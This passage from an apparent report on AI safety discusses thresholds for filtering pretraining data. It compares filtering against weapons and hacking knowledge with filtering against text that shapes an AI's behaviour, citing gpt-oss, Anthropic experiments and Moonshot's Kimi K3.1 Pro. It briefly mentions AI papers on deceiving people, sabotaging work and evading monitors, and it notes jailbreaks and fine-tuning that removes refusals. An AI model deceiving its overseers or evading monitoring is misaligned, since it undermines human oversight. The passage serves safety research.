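High recall does more damage when the harmless documents near the threshold are valuable. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive weapons filter mainly hurt the model's performance in chemistry and biology. A similar filter for hacking would hurt its performance in computer security, which programmers need every day.

In the example with three thresholds, raising the filter's recall from 90% to 99% removed 555 harmless documents for each additional harmful document it caught. If each of those harmless documents is a security guide worth ten ordinary pages, the stricter threshold is worthwhile only when catching one more harmful document is worth more than 5,550 ordinary pages.

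Developers partly choose the limits of even a narrow target. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of exam questions to define what their model should not know. They acknowledge that this avoided a hard problem, since developers of real products must decide which dual-use knowledge is acceptable, and any line they draw leaves gray areas that people can exploit.

The case for a looser disposition filter is weakest when a few hundred documents share a rare trigger, because the developer can't write good examples to counter them without knowing the trigger. Even then, a somewhat stricter threshold may leave enough of these documents to teach the behavior, so a second scorer, or a search for clusters of similar documents among those the filter kept, would be a better use of effort.

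Some documents are targets for both filters. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive people or sabotage their work, along with documents that encourage such behavior. They expect this could make models both less capable of misbehaving and less inclined to. High recall might be justified for papers on evading monitoring systems for the same reason as for virus protocols, except that the model itself might be the one to misuse them. Filtering out these papers would also make the model less useful to researchers who design such monitors.

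### Weapons filters at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reports in the model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in 2025, that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

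Wallace and colleagues tested whether halving the biology data for gpt-oss had reduced its knowledge of biology by comparing it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. The two models did about equally well on general tests. The researchers trained both models not to refuse dangerous questions, then compared their knowledge of biology. gpt-oss did no worse than its general ability would predict. They conclude that filtering brought no easy improvement, though they suggest that an attacker may not gain much from further training on biology either.

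This is better evidence about halving the data than about the weapons filter, because halving is the only filtering difference they describe between the two models. Randomly removing half the documents works like a filter with 50% recall. By the earlier formula for rare facts, a fact that appears in ten documents would survive 99.9% of the time. We should therefore expect "no substantial effect" from halving, and a filter with high recall could still do much better.

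Anthropic has published more about how it chose a threshold, though for an experiment rather than a named product. Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds and plotted the loss of weapons knowledge against the loss of useful abilities. They chose a threshold at which the model lost a third of its measured weapons knowledge and its score did not fall significantly on any test of useful ability. This choice limited the harm from false positives and accepted the remaining false negatives.

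O'Brien and colleagues instead deliberately removed too much to keep misses low, and their models lost about two-thirds of the measured knowledge. The two teams used different models, corpora and tests, so the thresholds alone may not explain the difference in their results.

Neither company has disclosed its filter's error rates on a real corpus. Chen and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.94 for their classifier, but only on documents that a language model wrote. They also read samples of flagged documents and found that they matched what the filter was meant to remove, which suggests good precision but isn't evidence about recall. They don't report what share of the corpus they removed.

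O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, how they did it, or how they judged the result. A developer might reasonably keep a list of dangerous terms secret, but publishing a recall figure and a false positive rate would reveal little.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI faced the dual-use problem when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed hacking ability rising steadily as it scaled up this training, although nobody had set out to teach the model to hack.

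Moonshot traced the rise to security content in the midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model earns rewards for completing tasks successfully. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the model's choosing.

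The scores below are from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the 57-point gain over Kimi K3, and the released model is still very capable at hacking.

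Another possible reason, besides missed documents and general programming skill, is that the removal came late. Maier says it covered midtraining and reinforcement learning, so the model would have kept what it learned about security in pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that a filter for medicine worked much less well when it started partway through training. Maier notes that the announcement gives no information about the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much Moonshot removed, at what threshold, or with what error rates.

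*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model harmless. Even a modest cut in capability can meet that goal. On Moonshot's test, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. Moonshot also argues that open-weight models help more organizations secure their software, including old systems that rarely get attention.

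OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as they could make it and found that it added little to what other open-weight models could already do, which contributed to the decision to release it. Under the threshold rule, a miss matters less when other capable models exist, because a leaked fact does less harm if people can already get it elsewhere. But each release raises the baseline for the next developer's comparison, so a series of small steps could make a lot of dangerous knowledge freely available without any one developer having added much.

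### Changing the action instead of the threshold

A developer who wants to miss fewer harmful documents without removing more harmless ones can do something milder than removal to the flagged documents. The best alternative depends on whether the filter targets dispositions or hazardous knowledge.

Adding comments to documents suits dispositions, and a false positive adds little text to the training data. The comments that Minder and colleagues added were on average about a twentieth as long as the documents, so they made up only 0.55% of the training mix even though about 10% of documents had them.

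Minder and colleagues' models trained on commented text resisted jailbreaks better than those trained on filtered or unfiltered text. When comments appeared throughout pretraining, the models ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their values and made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike those in the training data. These benefits shrank when post-training did not use the same kind of reflections.

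Comments do not protect against hazardous knowledge, because the model still learns the facts in the document, and a jailbreak may extract them. Chen and colleagues make the same objection to tagging harmful documents with a special token.

Hiding individual tokens works better for hazardous knowledge than for dispositions. Suppose a harmless 1,000-token page contains 40 tokens that look dangerous. Hiding those tokens loses a twenty-fifth as much text as removing the page. If a miss is 99 times as bad as wrongly removing the page, the developer should remove the page at a 1% chance of harm, but can hide the tokens at a chance of only about 0.04%. With dispositions, the harm can lie in the plot, so a story in which a ship's computer deceives the crew may not contain a single harmful word to hide.

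A developer can also filter one training stage strictly and another more loosely. For hazardous knowledge, pretraining should get the strict filter because that stage contains most of the text. When O'Brien and colleagues loosened only the midtraining filter, removals in that stage fell by nearly half, and the average score on the weapons-related exams rose by only half a point.

For dispositions, the evidence conflicts on when filtering matters most. Tice and colleagues found that text about misbehaving AI did the most damage when it came late, which favors a strict filter in midtraining and a looser one before it. The strict filter would be fairly inexpensive because midtraining data is small enough for a better scorer. But Minder and colleagues found that early text shaped values more. Comments added only in midtraining did not change the model's value ranking, though they reduced jailbreaks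 at least as well as comments added from the start. On dilemmas with a risky option, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in the smaller model to 19 in the larger one. The findings may conflict because bad text and good comments work differently. Until someone directly tests the effect of harmful documents that a filter misses, a developer has no strong reason to leave either stage unfiltered.

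### Open-weight and closed models

High recall on hazardous knowledge matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can get around most other safeguards. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests and brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its abilities. They assumed an attacker who has technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but can't train a comparable model from scratch. A filter helps against such an attacker only if the missing knowledge is hard to put back, so the developer should test this before release by fine-tuning the model on the target subject.

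The developer of a closed model can keep dual-use knowledge in the model and control who has access to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the general-use version, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A strict pretraining filter would have removed the dual-use knowledge from both versions. OpenAI treated GPT-5's thinking model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turned on additional safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

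These access controls justify a higher threshold for closed models, especially in fields like security where wrong removals do a lot of harm. Filtering is still useful for these models, because O'Brien and colleagues expect that some attacks will always get past the classifiers that screen users' requests. If a model stays ignorant even after determined attempts to draw the knowledge out, that is strong evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability. Access controls also stop helping if someone steals the model's weights.

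Open and closed models should have similar filters for dispositions, because most users of either want an assistant that behaves well. The developer of a closed model can correct a bad disposition after release with an update, while people may keep using an old copy of an open model for years. That is a reason to test open models more thoroughly before release, and perhaps to filter their data a little more strictly. But stricter filtering would mainly protect ordinary users, since anyone who wants an open model to behave badly can fine-tune it to do so.
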